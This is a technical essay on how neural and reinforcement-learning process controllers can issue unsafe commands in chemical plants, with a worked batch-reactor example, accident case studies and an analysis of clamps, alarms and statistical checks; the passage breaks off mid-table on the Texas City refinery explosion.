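Reinforcement learning from historical records adds another source of error. The program estimates the long-term value of each command, partly from the highest estimated value among the commands available at the next step. Many of those commands never appear in the records, so their estimates may be far off, and taking the highest one favours overestimates. If ten untried commands are all worth 0 and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −5 and 5, the highest estimate will average about 4. The policy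 then selects an untried command because its value is overestimated. Durkin and colleagues used a method that avoids estimating untried commands, and added a correction step at run time.

### Wrong simulators and incomplete rewards

Training on a simulator avoids the problem of historical records, since the program can try any command. But the policy then depends on the simulator being accurate. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the values in a known set of equations from uncertainty about the equations themselves. An engineer can give a range for an uncertain reaction rate, but allowing for a side reaction missing from the model is much harder.

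A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) does this for a bioprocess by drawing new starting conditions and reaction parameters for each run. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the method helps only when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training. Very wide variation can also make a policy overcautious or less precise.

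A policy trained on a perfect simulator can also go wrong if the reward leaves out the hazard or penalizes it too lightly. In the reactor of Durkin and colleagues, the policy earns reward mainly by bringing temperature and polymer concentration closer to their setpoints. The formula applies a penalty of 1,000 for thermal runaway when the temperature error falls below −50. If the error is setpoint minus measurement, the penalty begins at 400 K for a setpoint of 350 K, but Durkin and colleagues put the start of runaway at about 365 K. Between 365 K and 400 K, the formula does not distinguish a runaway from an ordinary deviation from the setpoint. The policy can still learn from the later penalty, but only if its training data include enough runaways.

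A neural network can also learn to break a limit when the profit from doing so exceeds the penalty. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control*, Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson rewarded a simulated reactor's controller for profit. They subtracted 40 for each kg/m³ by which the product's density fell outside its limits, and 120 for each unit by which flow or temperature did. Under such a reward, a policy scores higher by breaking the density limit whenever an extra 1 kg/m³ adds more than 40 in profit.

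### How often trained controllers break limits

The same experiment, which the three ABB researchers presented in 2024, shows the effect of training on a wrong simulator. In the simulated "actual" process, the reaction rate was proportional to the concentrations of both ingredients. The four training models had different rate laws and wrong constants. In one of them, the rate depended on the square of one concentration, and a rate constant was about a tenth of its actual value. The policies chose the feed ratio, feed flow and temperature setpoint during a ten-day run, with a change of product grade on day five.

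All the policies kept the flow within its limits. A policy trained on a single model sometimes broke the density limit even before the grade change. One trained on a weighted mixture of the models stayed within the limit for five days. The grade change then took the process outside the range of the models, and both policies caused what the paper calls a "severe constraint violation". A third approach, which combined the commands of separately trained policies, was more reliable. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no violation rates for the policies. For comparison, a conventional optimiser with a perfect model met the limits in about 98% of operating conditions.

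In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) measured how often policies broke limits when there was no model error. They trained 288 policies to set the feed and two cooling-water temperatures of a simulated polymerisation reactor, with a high penalty for breaking limits, and tested each on 50 batches in the same simulation. Only 58 policies finished every batch within five hours. Of these, only two broke limits in less than 5% of observed states, and the best did so in 1.54%, or about six violations a batch. These figures would probably be worse on a plant that differed from the simulation.

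Restricting what the network could change worked much better. In the same study, other policies chose only the settings of an operating recipe and its PID controllers, and none of the three that the researchers selected broke a limit in 50 batches. However, 50 batches without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% per batch, at 95% confidence.

Networks that imitate an MPC controller have a related weakness. The most profitable operating point often lies right at a limit, so even a small copying error can push the process past it. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that a network with small approximation errors is not generally guaranteed to respect the limits or keep the process stable.

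*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) measured how far such networks exceed limits when they adjust a simulated nuclear reactor to changing power demand. One test used 500 demands too abrupt for even the original MPC controller to stay within the safety limits. The paper's own network violated the limits by about 20% more than the controller did, and the comparison networks by 34 to 44% more. On abrupt demands unlike those in training, the networks' violations were 10 to 24 times the controller's. These figures measure the size of violations in extreme cases, not their frequency in normal service. The cause was unfamiliar conditions rather than an error in the simulator. With an added safety layer, all the networks matched the MPC controller.

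Some experiments that add errors to a controller's model let the controller keep learning, so they do not test a finished policy. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) put errors of 10 to 20% into the terms of an MPC controller's reactor model, then let the controller learn through 600 short episodes on the true process. Learning this way would be too dangerous in a hazardous plant, so methods such as *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) test a policy before it takes control.

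### Faulty readings and hidden states

A well-trained policy can still send a wrong command if its inputs misrepresent the plant. Siang and colleagues mention pressure taps that give incorrect readings when plugged by fouling or cold. The EPA describes pH probes that pass calibration but respond very slowly. When the pH falls, such a probe keeps showing the old value, and the controller adds too little alkali. Once the reading catches up, the controller may add too much.

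Durkin and colleagues added random noise to their simulated measurements to make them more realistic. Such noise averages out over time, but a constant error does not. If the temperature sensor in their reactor read 5 K low, a controller with a setpoint of 350 K would hold the reactor at 355 K. The recorded temperature would match the setpoint, but the margin below the runaway temperature would shrink from 15 K to 10 K.

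Other important quantities have no sensor. The policy in that reactor receives nine numbers, including the temperature and the monomer and polymer concentrations, but not the initiator concentration, which affects the exact runaway temperature. As with the fouled cooling coils described earlier, the same readings can therefore come from a safe reactor or from one much closer to runaway. If no single command is safe for both, further training cannot solve the problem.

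Catalyst activity is another hidden state, and it can change over months or in a single day. Suppose a reactor releases 100·A·F kilowatts of heat, where A is the catalyst's activity and F is the feed in tonnes an hour, and the cooling system can remove 150 kW. The historical records date from when the catalyst was old and A was 0.5. A feed of 2 tonnes an hour released 100 kW, and the policy learned to use it. After a shutdown, the plant restarts with fresh catalyst and A = 1. The temperature and concentrations at the start are the same as before, so the policy again sets the feed to 2 tonnes an hour. The reactor now releases 200 kW, which is 50 kW more than the cooling system can remove, so its temperature climbs.

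Designers can give the network past readings as well as current ones. Ma and colleagues did this to deal with delays in a polymerisation process that Bloor and colleagues review. If the temperature has recently responded strongly to small changes in feed, the network can infer that the catalyst is active. But this works only after the process has responded, and just after a catalyst change the stored readings still reflect the old catalyst.

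## A worked example in a batch reactor

In the catalyst example, the temperature began to climb soon after the network made its mistake. In a semi-batch reactor, however, where operators load one reactant and then feed in the other over several hours, a wrong temperature setpoint can leave every reading normal until something else fails. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

### Unreacted feed at 80 °C and 60 °C

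A reactor holds an excess of reactant A. A pump adds reactant B at d = 2 kmol an hour for 5 hours, 10 kmol in all. Each kmol of B that reacts releases 150 MJ, and 10 MJ warms the contents by 1 K, so each unreacted kmol of B can heat the batch by 15 K. A neural controller chooses the temperature setpoint, normally 80 °C, and a cooling jacket holds the batch at that temperature.

Because A is in excess, the reaction consumes B at a rate kn, where n is the amount of unreacted B and k is the rate constant. The amount therefore changes as

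dn/dt = d − kn

It rises until the reaction consumes B as fast as the pump adds it, which happens at n = d/k. The gap between n and d/k shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays as exp(−kt). With no B in the reactor at the start,

n(t) = (d/k)(1 − exp(−kt))

At 80 °C, k is 2.0 per hour. The activation energy, which determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature, is 80 kJ/mol. With temperatures in kelvin and a gas constant of 8.314 J/(mol·K), the rate constant at 60 °C is

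k = 2.0 × exp[−(80,000/8.314) × (1/333.15 − 1/353.15)] ≈ 0.39 per hour

After 5 hours of feeding, the unreacted amounts are

80 °C: n = (2/2.0)(1 − exp(−10)) ≈ 1.0 kmol

60 °C: n = (2/0.39)(1 − exp(−1.95)) ≈ 4.4 kmol

Process-safety engineers call this build-up of unreacted feed accumulation. The colder batch contains more than four times as much of it.

### If the cooling fails

Suppose the cooling stops just as the feed ends. The remaining B keeps reacting, and its heat stays in the batch. The temperature the batch would then reach through the intended reaction alone is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR). Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, a lecture on assessing runaway hazards, calculates it as

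MTSR = T + X·ΔT

where T is the process temperature, ΔT is the rise if all the feed reacted without cooling, and X is the fraction of the feed that has accumulated. In Stoessel's example, a reaction at 40 °C with a ΔT of 135 K and 30% accumulation has an MTSR of 81 °C.

In the invented reactor, ΔT is 10 × 15 = 150 K. At 80 °C, 10% of the feed has accumulated, so the MTSR is 80 + 15 = 95 °C. At 60 °C, 44% has accumulated, so the MTSR is 60 + 66 = 126 °C. Suppose the product starts to decompose at 120 °C, releasing more heat and a large volume of gas. If cooling failed, the batch at 80 °C would stay at least 25 K below that temperature, but the batch at 60 °C would exceed it.

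The same calculation for other setpoints gives these results:

| Setpoint (°C) | k (per hour) | Unreacted B after 5 h (kmol) | MTSR (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 140 |
| 60 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 126 |
| 70 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 103 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 95 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 97 |

The MTSR is lowest at a setpoint near 82 °C and exceeds 120 °C at setpoints below about 62 °C. It would fall again in a very cold reactor, where almost nothing reacts and the batch starts from a lower temperature. Guo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors*, found that a plot of MTSR against process temperature tends to be S-shaped when the reaction is slow or releases a lot of heat.

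These figures rest on several simplifications. The calculation treats the heat capacity as constant, although the feed adds material that also has to warm up. If it took 11 MJ rather than 10 to warm the final batch by 1 K, the colder batch would reach 120 °C, where the decomposition starts, instead of 126 °C. The calculation also ignores the heat needed to warm the cold feed, which affects the cooling load during feeding but not the temperature rise afterwards. It assumes perfect mixing, exact temperature control while the cooling works, and no heat loss after it fails. Finally, a real decomposition has no sharp starting temperature. Stoessel uses the temperature from which the decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate without cooling.

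### The checks on the command

Before the feed begins, the network lowers the setpoint from 80 °C to 60 °C over two hours, in steps of 1 K every six minutes. Every command passes both the clamp, which allows 55 to 90 °C, and the rate limit of 15 K an hour. The commands also pass a reasonableness check, because each step is small and the plant has often run at 60 °C. Those runs used a slower recipe for the same product, which adds B at 1 kmol an hour for 10 hours.

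That recipe also explains the lower end of the range. At the slower feed rate, the MTSR is about 98 °C for a 60 °C setpoint and 110 °C for 55 °C, so the whole range is safe. Engineers could protect the faster recipe by raising the lower limit to 65 °C, which would keep its MTSR to at most 113 °C. But if somebody later doubled the feed rate and halved the feeding time, a 65 °C setpoint would give an MTSR of 143 °C, so that limit would be too low.

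The readings during the batch are reassuring. The high-temperature alarm is set at 90 °C, so lowering the temperature from 80 °C to 60 °C widens the margin from 10 K to 30 K. The cooling load also falls. After one hour of feeding, the reaction releases about 27 kW at 60 °C, compared with 72 kW at 80 °C. At the end of feeding, the figures are 71 kW and 83 kW. The load is lower because less of the feed has reacted, but an operator could easily take it as a sign of a calm batch. Comparing the heat removed with the heat that the feed should have released would reveal the unreacted feed, but none of these checks makes that comparison.

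No instrument in this reactor measures unreacted B. This assumption is realistic. Zhou and Matias (2026) note in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* that plants do not generally measure leftover reactants online and rely on indirect signs that a batch has finished.

If cooling fails at the end of feeding, the 60 °C batch warms slowly at first, by about 26 K an hour. It takes 31 minutes to reach the alarm at 90 °C, but only 8 more to reach 120 °C. A trip that stops the feed would not help, because all the B is already in the reactor. The alarm sounds sooner in the 80 °C batch, after about 22 minutes, but that batch levels off at 95 °C.

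The network's command does not cause a runaway by itself. With the cooling working, the 60 °C batch stays at 60 °C and the remaining B reacts away. The command creates the potential for a runaway, and a second event, here the cooling failure, releases it. Under the definition used earlier, the command therefore counts as wrong only if the safe operating limits allow for that failure. For this reactor, they would have to include the condition

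T + 15n ≤ 120

At 60 °C, the condition allows 4 kmol of unreacted B, and the batch exceeds this after about 3.9 hours of feeding.

### Why a network might choose 60 °C

Suppose a side reaction slowly turns the product into an unwanted by-product, with an activation energy of 120 kJ/mol. Cooling from 80 °C to 60 °C slows the main reaction by a factor of 5 and the side reaction by a factor of almost 12. The colder batch needs 9.7 hours instead of 1.2 from the end of feeding until 99% of the B has reacted, but it makes about three-quarters less by-product. If the reward counts by-product and ignores accumulation, 60 °C is the better choice.

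A reward that also penalised batch time for commercial reasons would favour 80 °C, which is safer. But it might also teach the network to feed at a low temperature and then warm the batch to finish it quickly. Warming 4.4 kmol of unreacted B to 80 °C would release heat at about 367 kW, more than four times the normal load at that temperature. If the jacket could not remove that much heat, the network's command to warm the batch would be the second event.

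Experience may not correct the policy either. The MTSR is above 120 °C from 3.9 hours after feeding starts until about 15 minutes after it ends, or roughly 1.4 hours per batch. Stoessel's example runaway scenario assumes that the cold-water supply fails once a year. If the invented plant ran one batch a day and its cooling failed that often, at random times, a failure would occur during those 1.4 hours about once in 17 or 18 years, or once in 6,400 batches. Training in a simulator that never includes a cooling failure would not teach the network to avoid 60 °C.

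Published reinforcement-learning studies differ on whether the reward accounts for accumulation of unreacted feed. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, test their method on a simulated semi-batch reactor. The reward is the amount of product at the end, minus penalties when the temperature exceeds 420 K or the volume exceeds 800 litres. Unreacted feed affects the score only if it reduces the final product, so a dangerous build-up halfway through a batch goes unpenalised if the feed reacts by the end. The best policy in this benchmark runs close to the upper temperature limit, so omitting accumulation from the reward may do little harm. The omission would matter more in a process where lower temperatures earned a higher reward.

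Other designers do account for the hazard. *Optimal control of batch processes via a deterministic Q-learning method* (2019) limits the temperature that a semi-batch reactor could reach if its cooling failed. The polymerisation reactor that Brandner and Lucia simulated has a similar limit on its adiabatic temperature, the temperature it would reach if no heat escaped. A simulator can calculate these temperatures exactly because it tracks every ingredient, but a plant would need an estimate of the unreacted feed.

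### Accidents in reactors that were too cold

AIChE's *A process that is too cool may not be safe!* (2018), a safety bulletin for plant workers, warns that both the upper and lower temperature limits are critical. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) lists a low operating temperature and reactant accumulation among the standard events that can start an accident. Stoessel recommends an interlock that stops the feed when the reactor is too hot or too cold.

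The accident most like the invented case destroyed a reactor at a dye works in Huddersfield, England, in 1996. Partington and Waldram (2001), in *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate*, report that operators were feeding nitrosyl sulphuric acid into a batch that was supposed to stay between 30 and 40 °C. When the batch reached 50 °C, they stopped the feed, accidentally cooled the batch too far, and resumed feeding at 25 °C. The temperature fell to about 21 °C, then climbed to at least 60 °C, and the vessel burst. Nobody was hurt.

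In laboratory tests at 50 °C, about 17% of the reaction heat was released after the feed had stopped. The share rose to 28% at 40 °C and 80% at 30 °C. The plant's instructions permitted 30 °C, so a setpoint within the approved range could have left most of the heat unreleased when the feed stopped.

The investigation also supports the distinction between creating the potential for a runaway and triggering one. Partington and Waldram estimated that about 30% of the acid had accumulated, but they could not reproduce the runaway in simulations from that alone. They had to add 34 kW of heat for about an hour. A leaking or open steam valve could have supplied it, but they could not establish the actual source. Their inquiry was not official, as Partington worked for the company and Waldram for the laboratory that ran the tests.

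The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated an explosion that killed two workers at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, in August 2008. According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the vessel that exploded was used to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators normally kept it at about 135 °C so that incoming methomyl decomposed quickly instead of accumulating. An interlock held the feed valve shut when the vessel was too cold. The heater had trouble reaching the required temperature, and some operators had grown used to bypassing the interlock during start-up.

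On the day of the explosion they bypassed it again and fed the vessel without first filling it with hot solvent. That evening the contents were at only 60 to 65 °C. Faults upstream had also made the feed far too concentrated. The CSB estimated that the vessel held at least 40% methomyl, but its cooler could handle an average of only about 0.5%. No instrument measured the concentration, and a laboratory result took more than an hour. When the decomposition began to raise the temperature, the control-room operator thought the heater was working, although its steam valve was closed. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., and the vessel exploded eight minutes later.

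People made these decisions and departed from the start-up procedure in several ways at once, so the accident is evidence about accumulation rather than about neural networks. It also shows that a runaway can happen without a separate cooling failure. Flow through the cooler stopped shortly before the explosion, but the CSB concluded that even full flow could not have removed enough heat.

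## Why limits, alarms and reasonableness checks miss the error

The cold batch passed a clamp, a rate limit and a reasonableness check, and no alarm sounded until after the cooling had failed. These safeguards stop many errors, but what each one compares determines which errors it stops.

### Clamps

A clamp compares one command with two fixed numbers, so it limits how far any upstream fault can move the valve. Clamps on several commands together allow a box-shaped region of commands, but the safe region usually has a different shape, as with the ethylene and oxygen feeds described earlier.

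Suppose two valves feed a reactor. Each can pass up to 12 tonnes an hour, but the cooling can handle only 12 tonnes an hour in total. Clamping each valve at 12 would allow a total of 24. Clamping each at 6 would be safe, but would rule out half of the safe combinations, such as 10 through one valve and 1 through the other. With n valves sharing one total, even the least restrictive safe clamps allow only a fraction n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations. For nine valves, the number on the butadiene unit at Kawasaki, this is less than 0.1%. Fixed clamps can also become unsafe when conditions change. If warm weather cuts the cooling capacity to 9 tonnes an hour, clamps at 6 still allow a total of 12.

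A clamp is most useful when engineers derive it from a hazard instead of from the valve's range. The CSB gives an example in its 2024 report on a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. One drum was too full, so an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a gas-treatment unit. The naphtha overfilled a tower there and ran through a bypass into a second drum that normally held only fuel gas. Workers draining that drum released naphtha to the ground, and the vapour ignited. Although the command came from a person, it was within the valve's range and made sense for the first drum, yet it caused the second to flood.

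The refinery has since fitted a stop that prevents the valve from opening more than 41%, which lets through about 10,000 barrels a day out of an estimated 30,000. The stop would limit a neural controller just as it limits an operator. It protects the tower only while 10,000 barrels a day can flow out, so it would not work if the outlet were blocked.

### Rate limits

A rate limit compares each command with the one before. It stops sudden jumps, such as those from a typing error or a software fault, and gives people time to notice a slower error. But small steps can add up to a large error. A valve limited to 2% of its range per minute can still go from closed to fully open in 50 minutes. If an operator takes 15 minutes to notice, the valve has moved 30% of its range at that rate.

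A rate limit also slows the correction. In the example above, the valve would need another 15 minutes to return. Engineers can allow faster moves in the safe direction, for instance by letting a fuel valve close faster than it opens. This works only where one direction is always safe, which is not true of the coagulant dose described earlier. The CSB suggests that automatic controls at Toledo could have restricted changes in the crude oil mix to small steps or set ranges, but makes an exception for emergencies.

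### Checks on the sensor signal

Many industrial instruments send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, separates readings from fault signals in its recommendation NE 43. According to Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, currents from 3.8 to 20.5 mA carry the measurement, and currents of 3.6 mA or less or 21 mA or more indicate a failure. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* lists a faulty converter, a wiring error and a loss of auxiliary power among the failures NE 43 covers. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) says that early warning of such faults lets control systems limit their effects.

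The NE 43 check tests only whether the current is within the permitted band. If a transmitter that covers levels from 0 to 4 m sticks at 2 m, it keeps sending 12 mA, which is a valid signal, even when the level is 3.5 m and the current should be 18 mA. The check also cannot detect a wrong command that the network calculates from correct readings.

### Alarms and the time they leave

A high or low alarm compares a measurement with a fixed limit. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), repeats the definition in ISA-18.2, the society's American alarm standard. By that definition, an alarm indicates an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an "abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), grew out of ISA-18.2 and gives alarms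 the same purpose.

Neither standard treats the limit as a number that engineers can choose in isolation. According to ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), engineers document the cause, the consequence and the operator's action along with each limit. An interviewee in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* adds that they need to know how much time is available to prevent the consequence and the longest time an operator takes to respond. For a measurement that rises toward a dangerous value C, this means setting the alarm limit L so that

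L ≤ C − v·t

where v is the fastest possible rise and t is the longest response time.

If the tank described earlier, which overflows at 4 m, had ten times the floor area, each percentage point of valve opening above 40% would raise the level by 0.1 cm a minute. A fully open valve would raise it by 6 cm a minute. If an operator needed up to 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and shut the inlet, the alarm limit could be no higher than 3.4 m. If a neural controller wrongly opened the valve to 60% and left it there, the level would climb by 2 cm a minute, and the operator would have 30 minutes to respond after the alarm sounded at 3.4 m.

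The alarm catches this error regardless of its cause, which could be a reversed gain, a gap in the training data or a badly chosen reward. A simple limit is enough when the hazard is measured, develops slowly and has an alarm. The limit needs no process model, and engineers can test it by filling the tank.

The protection depends heavily on how quickly operators respond. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) cites a study by Nova Chemicals and the ASM Consortium, an industry group concerned with abnormal situations. Operators took 18.1 minutes to deal with an abnormal situation with traditional displays and 10.6 minutes with improved ones. With an 18-minute response, the tank's limit would have to be about 2.9 m. The study found that operators with traditional displays noticed problems before an alarm only 10% of the time, so operators would be a poor substitute for the alarm.

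In the original, smaller tank, a fully open valve raises the level by 60 cm a minute. To give the operator 10 minutes to respond, an alarm would have to be 6 m below the rim, but the tank is only 4 m deep. If a clamp limits the valve to 50%, the level rises by at most 10 cm a minute, and an alarm at 3 m gives the operator 10 minutes. A clamp and an alarm can therefore protect a tank that neither could protect alone. This assumes that liquid is still flowing out. If the outlet pump stops, an inlet valve at 50% raises the level by 50 cm a minute, and the operator has two minutes.

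An alarm also needs something to measure, and the reactor had no instrument for unreacted feed. Even when an alarm is well placed, the operator has to work out the response from the condition of the process. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents that operate chemical processes, makes this point about the 22 alarms in its benchmark, most of which are set to go off before the process reaches the corresponding protective limit.

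### When another loop hides the error

Alarms monitor the variables that other controllers are meant to hold steady. Those controllers can compensate for a wrong command, so nothing appears wrong until their valves reach the end of their range.

Suppose the smaller tank has no clamp, and a PID controller holds its level at 2 m by moving the outlet valve. With the inlet at 40%, the outlet is 50% open, and a fully open outlet can balance an inlet at 80%. A neural controller then opens the inlet by 0.1 percentage points a minute. For the first 400 minutes, the level stays at 2 m while the outlet valve gradually opens. Once the valve is fully open, the level rises, slowly at first. It reaches the 3 m alarm 45 minutes later, and the tank overflows less than 19 minutes after that.

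An alarm on the outlet valve's position would give much more warning. Set at 85% open, it would sound after 280 minutes, two hours before the valve reached its limit. It would be easy to add, since the control system already has the position it sent to the valve.

An instrument at the end of its range can similarly hide a problem. At Toledo, the flow through one naphtha line exceeded the range of its meter. The CSB found that the misleading reading kept the day-shift operator from seeing that the controls could no longer reliably hold the level in the first drum.

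### Reasonableness checks on one value

A common reasonableness check accepts a value if it lies within three standard deviations of its average. The standard deviation measures how widely the value normally varies. This check catches possible but very unusual values that a clamp would allow.

A check that flags values more than three standard deviations from the average of the past 24 hours can miss a slow drift, because the average follows the drift. A value that rises steadily stays ahead of that average by 12 hours' worth of drift. Any steady rise slower than a quarter of a standard deviation per hour will therefore pass indefinitely, even though it can add up to almost six standard deviations a day. A fixed average would expose a drift at about that speed after 12 hours, but it would also flag correct responses to new conditions, such as the larger chlorine dose that a higher flow requires.

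### Checking two readings together

Two readings can each be normal but be abnormal together. In a reactor, the feed rate and the heat removed by cooling usually rise and fall together. In the cold batch, the heat removed was too low for the feed rate.

Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, measures how unusual the pair is. Let z₁ and z₂ be the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation, which is 1 when they always move together. Then

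T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the readings follow a normal distribution and the averages come from a long period of operation, 99% of pairs of readings from normal operation have a T² below 9.2. The table uses a correlation of 0.95 and limits of three standard deviations on each reading.

| z₁ | z₂ | T² | Single limits | Joint limit of 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | 160 | Pass | Fail |
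| +0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| +2 | +2 | 4.1 | Pass | Pass |
| +2.9 | +2.9 | 8.6 | Pass | Pass |

The joint test detects readings that move apart by as little as half a standard deviation each way. But when the readings move together in the usual direction, it allows almost exactly what the single limits allow. A controller that gradually raised the feed toward the cooling system's limit would move both readings this way. Compensation by another loop often has the same effect. In the tank with the PID controller, for example, the inlet and outlet valves open together, as they do in normal operation.

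For more than two readings, the formula becomes

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of readings, m their averages and S the matrix of their variances and covariances. Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin set out a way of applying such tests to whole plants in *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance* (1991). Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calls it the founding reference in the field. The method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation during a reference period. One statistic then measures how far the plant has moved along those patterns, and another measures how far it has departed from them. Kresta and colleagues already saw the central difficulty, which is the choice of reference period. If it covers too little of normal operation, the test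 raises too many alarms, and if it covers too much, the test misses real problems.

A joint check can also be simple. After the fire, the Toledo refinery added an alarm that compares two level gauges on the fuel-gas drum. One gauge is calibrated for a water-based solution, while the other is accurate for any liquid. According to the CSB, a difference of more than 10% strongly suggests that the drum contains hydrocarbons, which neither gauge could show alone.

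### Detection rates on a real plant

Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, measured how well such checks detect disturbances that stay inside normal limits. The experiment used recordings of 143 measured or commanded values from a sodium test loop and 53 from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Blakely altered the recordings as an attacker might, for example by making a sensor drift or imitating an operator's small setpoint changes. The disturbances had four levels of severity, and only the fourth was designed to exceed each channel's permitted range.

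A simple limit alarm tested on the sodium loop raised no false alarms but detected very little. Across eight types of disturbance, the median share of disturbed samples it flagged was zero at the first three levels and 10.9% at the fourth. It did better on a disturbance that pushed sensors to extreme values, flagging 67% of samples at the third level and 83% at the fourth. It could not detect the imitation of an operator, because that disturbance changed only commands and the alarm read only sensors.

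Statistical tests did much better. Four classical methods, including T² and PCA, were set to raise false alarms on no more than 0.1% of normal samples. At the second level, the best of them flagged essentially every disturbed sample for seven of the nine disturbances on the sodium loop, but only 6% for an artificial flow oscillation. When Blakely replaced live readings with a replay of earlier ones, every method failed, because the replayed readings were normal for a different time.

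A method based on how fast values change missed the same kinds of error as a rate limit. It did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset, and it rated a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise.

These results support joint checks, but they probably overstate how well such checks would detect a neural controller's mistakes. Blakely changed selected values in a recording, so the rest of the plant did not respond. After a real command, other readings would move too, perhaps in their usual pattern, and other loops would compensate. Blakely leaves open whether this would make detection easier or harder. The sodium loop was also in steady operation for 96.4% of the labelled segments and had no start-ups or shutdowns, for which a network's training data are often sparse. The test data came from the same period as the training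 data.

### Tighter limits and limits that follow the process

Engineers could catch more errors by tightening every limit, but this would also cause more false alarms, which take up operators' attention. Suppose a control system checks a normally distributed reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. If the samples were independent, a high alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound falsely about 4 times a day. At two standard deviations, it would sound falsely about 66 times. Real readings change more slowly, so there would be fewer false alarms. A deadband also prevents repeated alarms near the limit. In *OperAItor*, an alarm that activates at L clears only when the reading falls below L − h. The joint test has the same problem with false alarms. Blakely calculates that a 99% limit, which implies a false-alarm rate of 1%, would produce about 29 false alarms a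 day, compared with about 3 at a rate of 0.1%.

Operators have little attention to spare. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator, or 12 an hour. Five alarms that each sounded 66 times a day would exceed that target on their own. At Toledo, the CSB counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 300 an hour. The high-level alarm on the fuel-gas drum sounded 29 minutes after the operator opened the naphtha valve. It had a high priority, but it was one of 55 alarms in seven minutes, and an operator did not radio for someone to check the drum until the end of those seven minutes. The CSB has since asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods. Its *Board Action Report* (2025) lists targets for the number of floods, their duration, the number of alarms in each and the peak rate.

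A tighter clamp takes no attention but can cost production. In the smaller tank, the valve can close by 5 points a minute, so a valve that is e points above 40% lets the level rise by another e²/10 cm while it closes. The highest safe opening at a level of h cm is therefore

40 + √(10 × (400 − h))

This gives 84% at 2 m, 71% at 3 m, 62% at 3.5 m and 54% at 3.8 m. A fixed clamp safe up to 3.5 m would have to be 62%, which halves the fastest filling rate at 2 m. A limit that followed the formula would allow fast filling when the tank was low. It would also reject the wrong command from the earlier example. That command opened the valve to 60% and brought the level to 3.68 m, where the limit is 58%.

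Alarm limits can also change with the process. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes ISA guidance with examples of control systems that adjust alarm settings automatically when the operating state changes. This can reduce nuisance alarms as well as tighten protection. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) says that alarms can stay on for more than a day because their limits should depend on the operating state but don't, and that failing to use state-based alarms can cause alarm floods.

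But such a limit, like the added check on the chlorine pump, depends on its measurements. If the tank's outlet were shut, the safe opening at 3.5 m would be 22% instead of 62%, and a formula based only on the level would not account for the difference. A recipe-specific temperature limit would have protected the reactor only if the control system knew which recipe was running.

The Toledo refinery could have had a limit of this kind. The CSB found that a design team may have deleted a planned interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high. According to a project note, the interlock was good design but only the relief valve was needed. The interlock would have left the naphtha valve's full capacity available until the level became high, whereas the stop fitted after the fire permanently removes about two-thirds of it. However, the stop does not depend on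 a level reading.

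## Checking the plant against balances and estimators

An interlock that acts on a tower's level works only if the level reading is right. Engineers can check the reading against the conservation of mass. For any vessel,

dM/dt = F_in − F_out

where M is the mass inside and the two F terms are the total flows in and out. If the level and the flow meters do not fit this equation, an instrument is wrong or the vessel is leaking.

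### A tower that filled while its level reading fell

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), feed entered the tower for about three hours while the valve on its bottom outlet was shut. The tower was 52 m tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. The CSB later worked out the actual levels:

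| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading (m) | Actual level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 | 43 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 | 48 |

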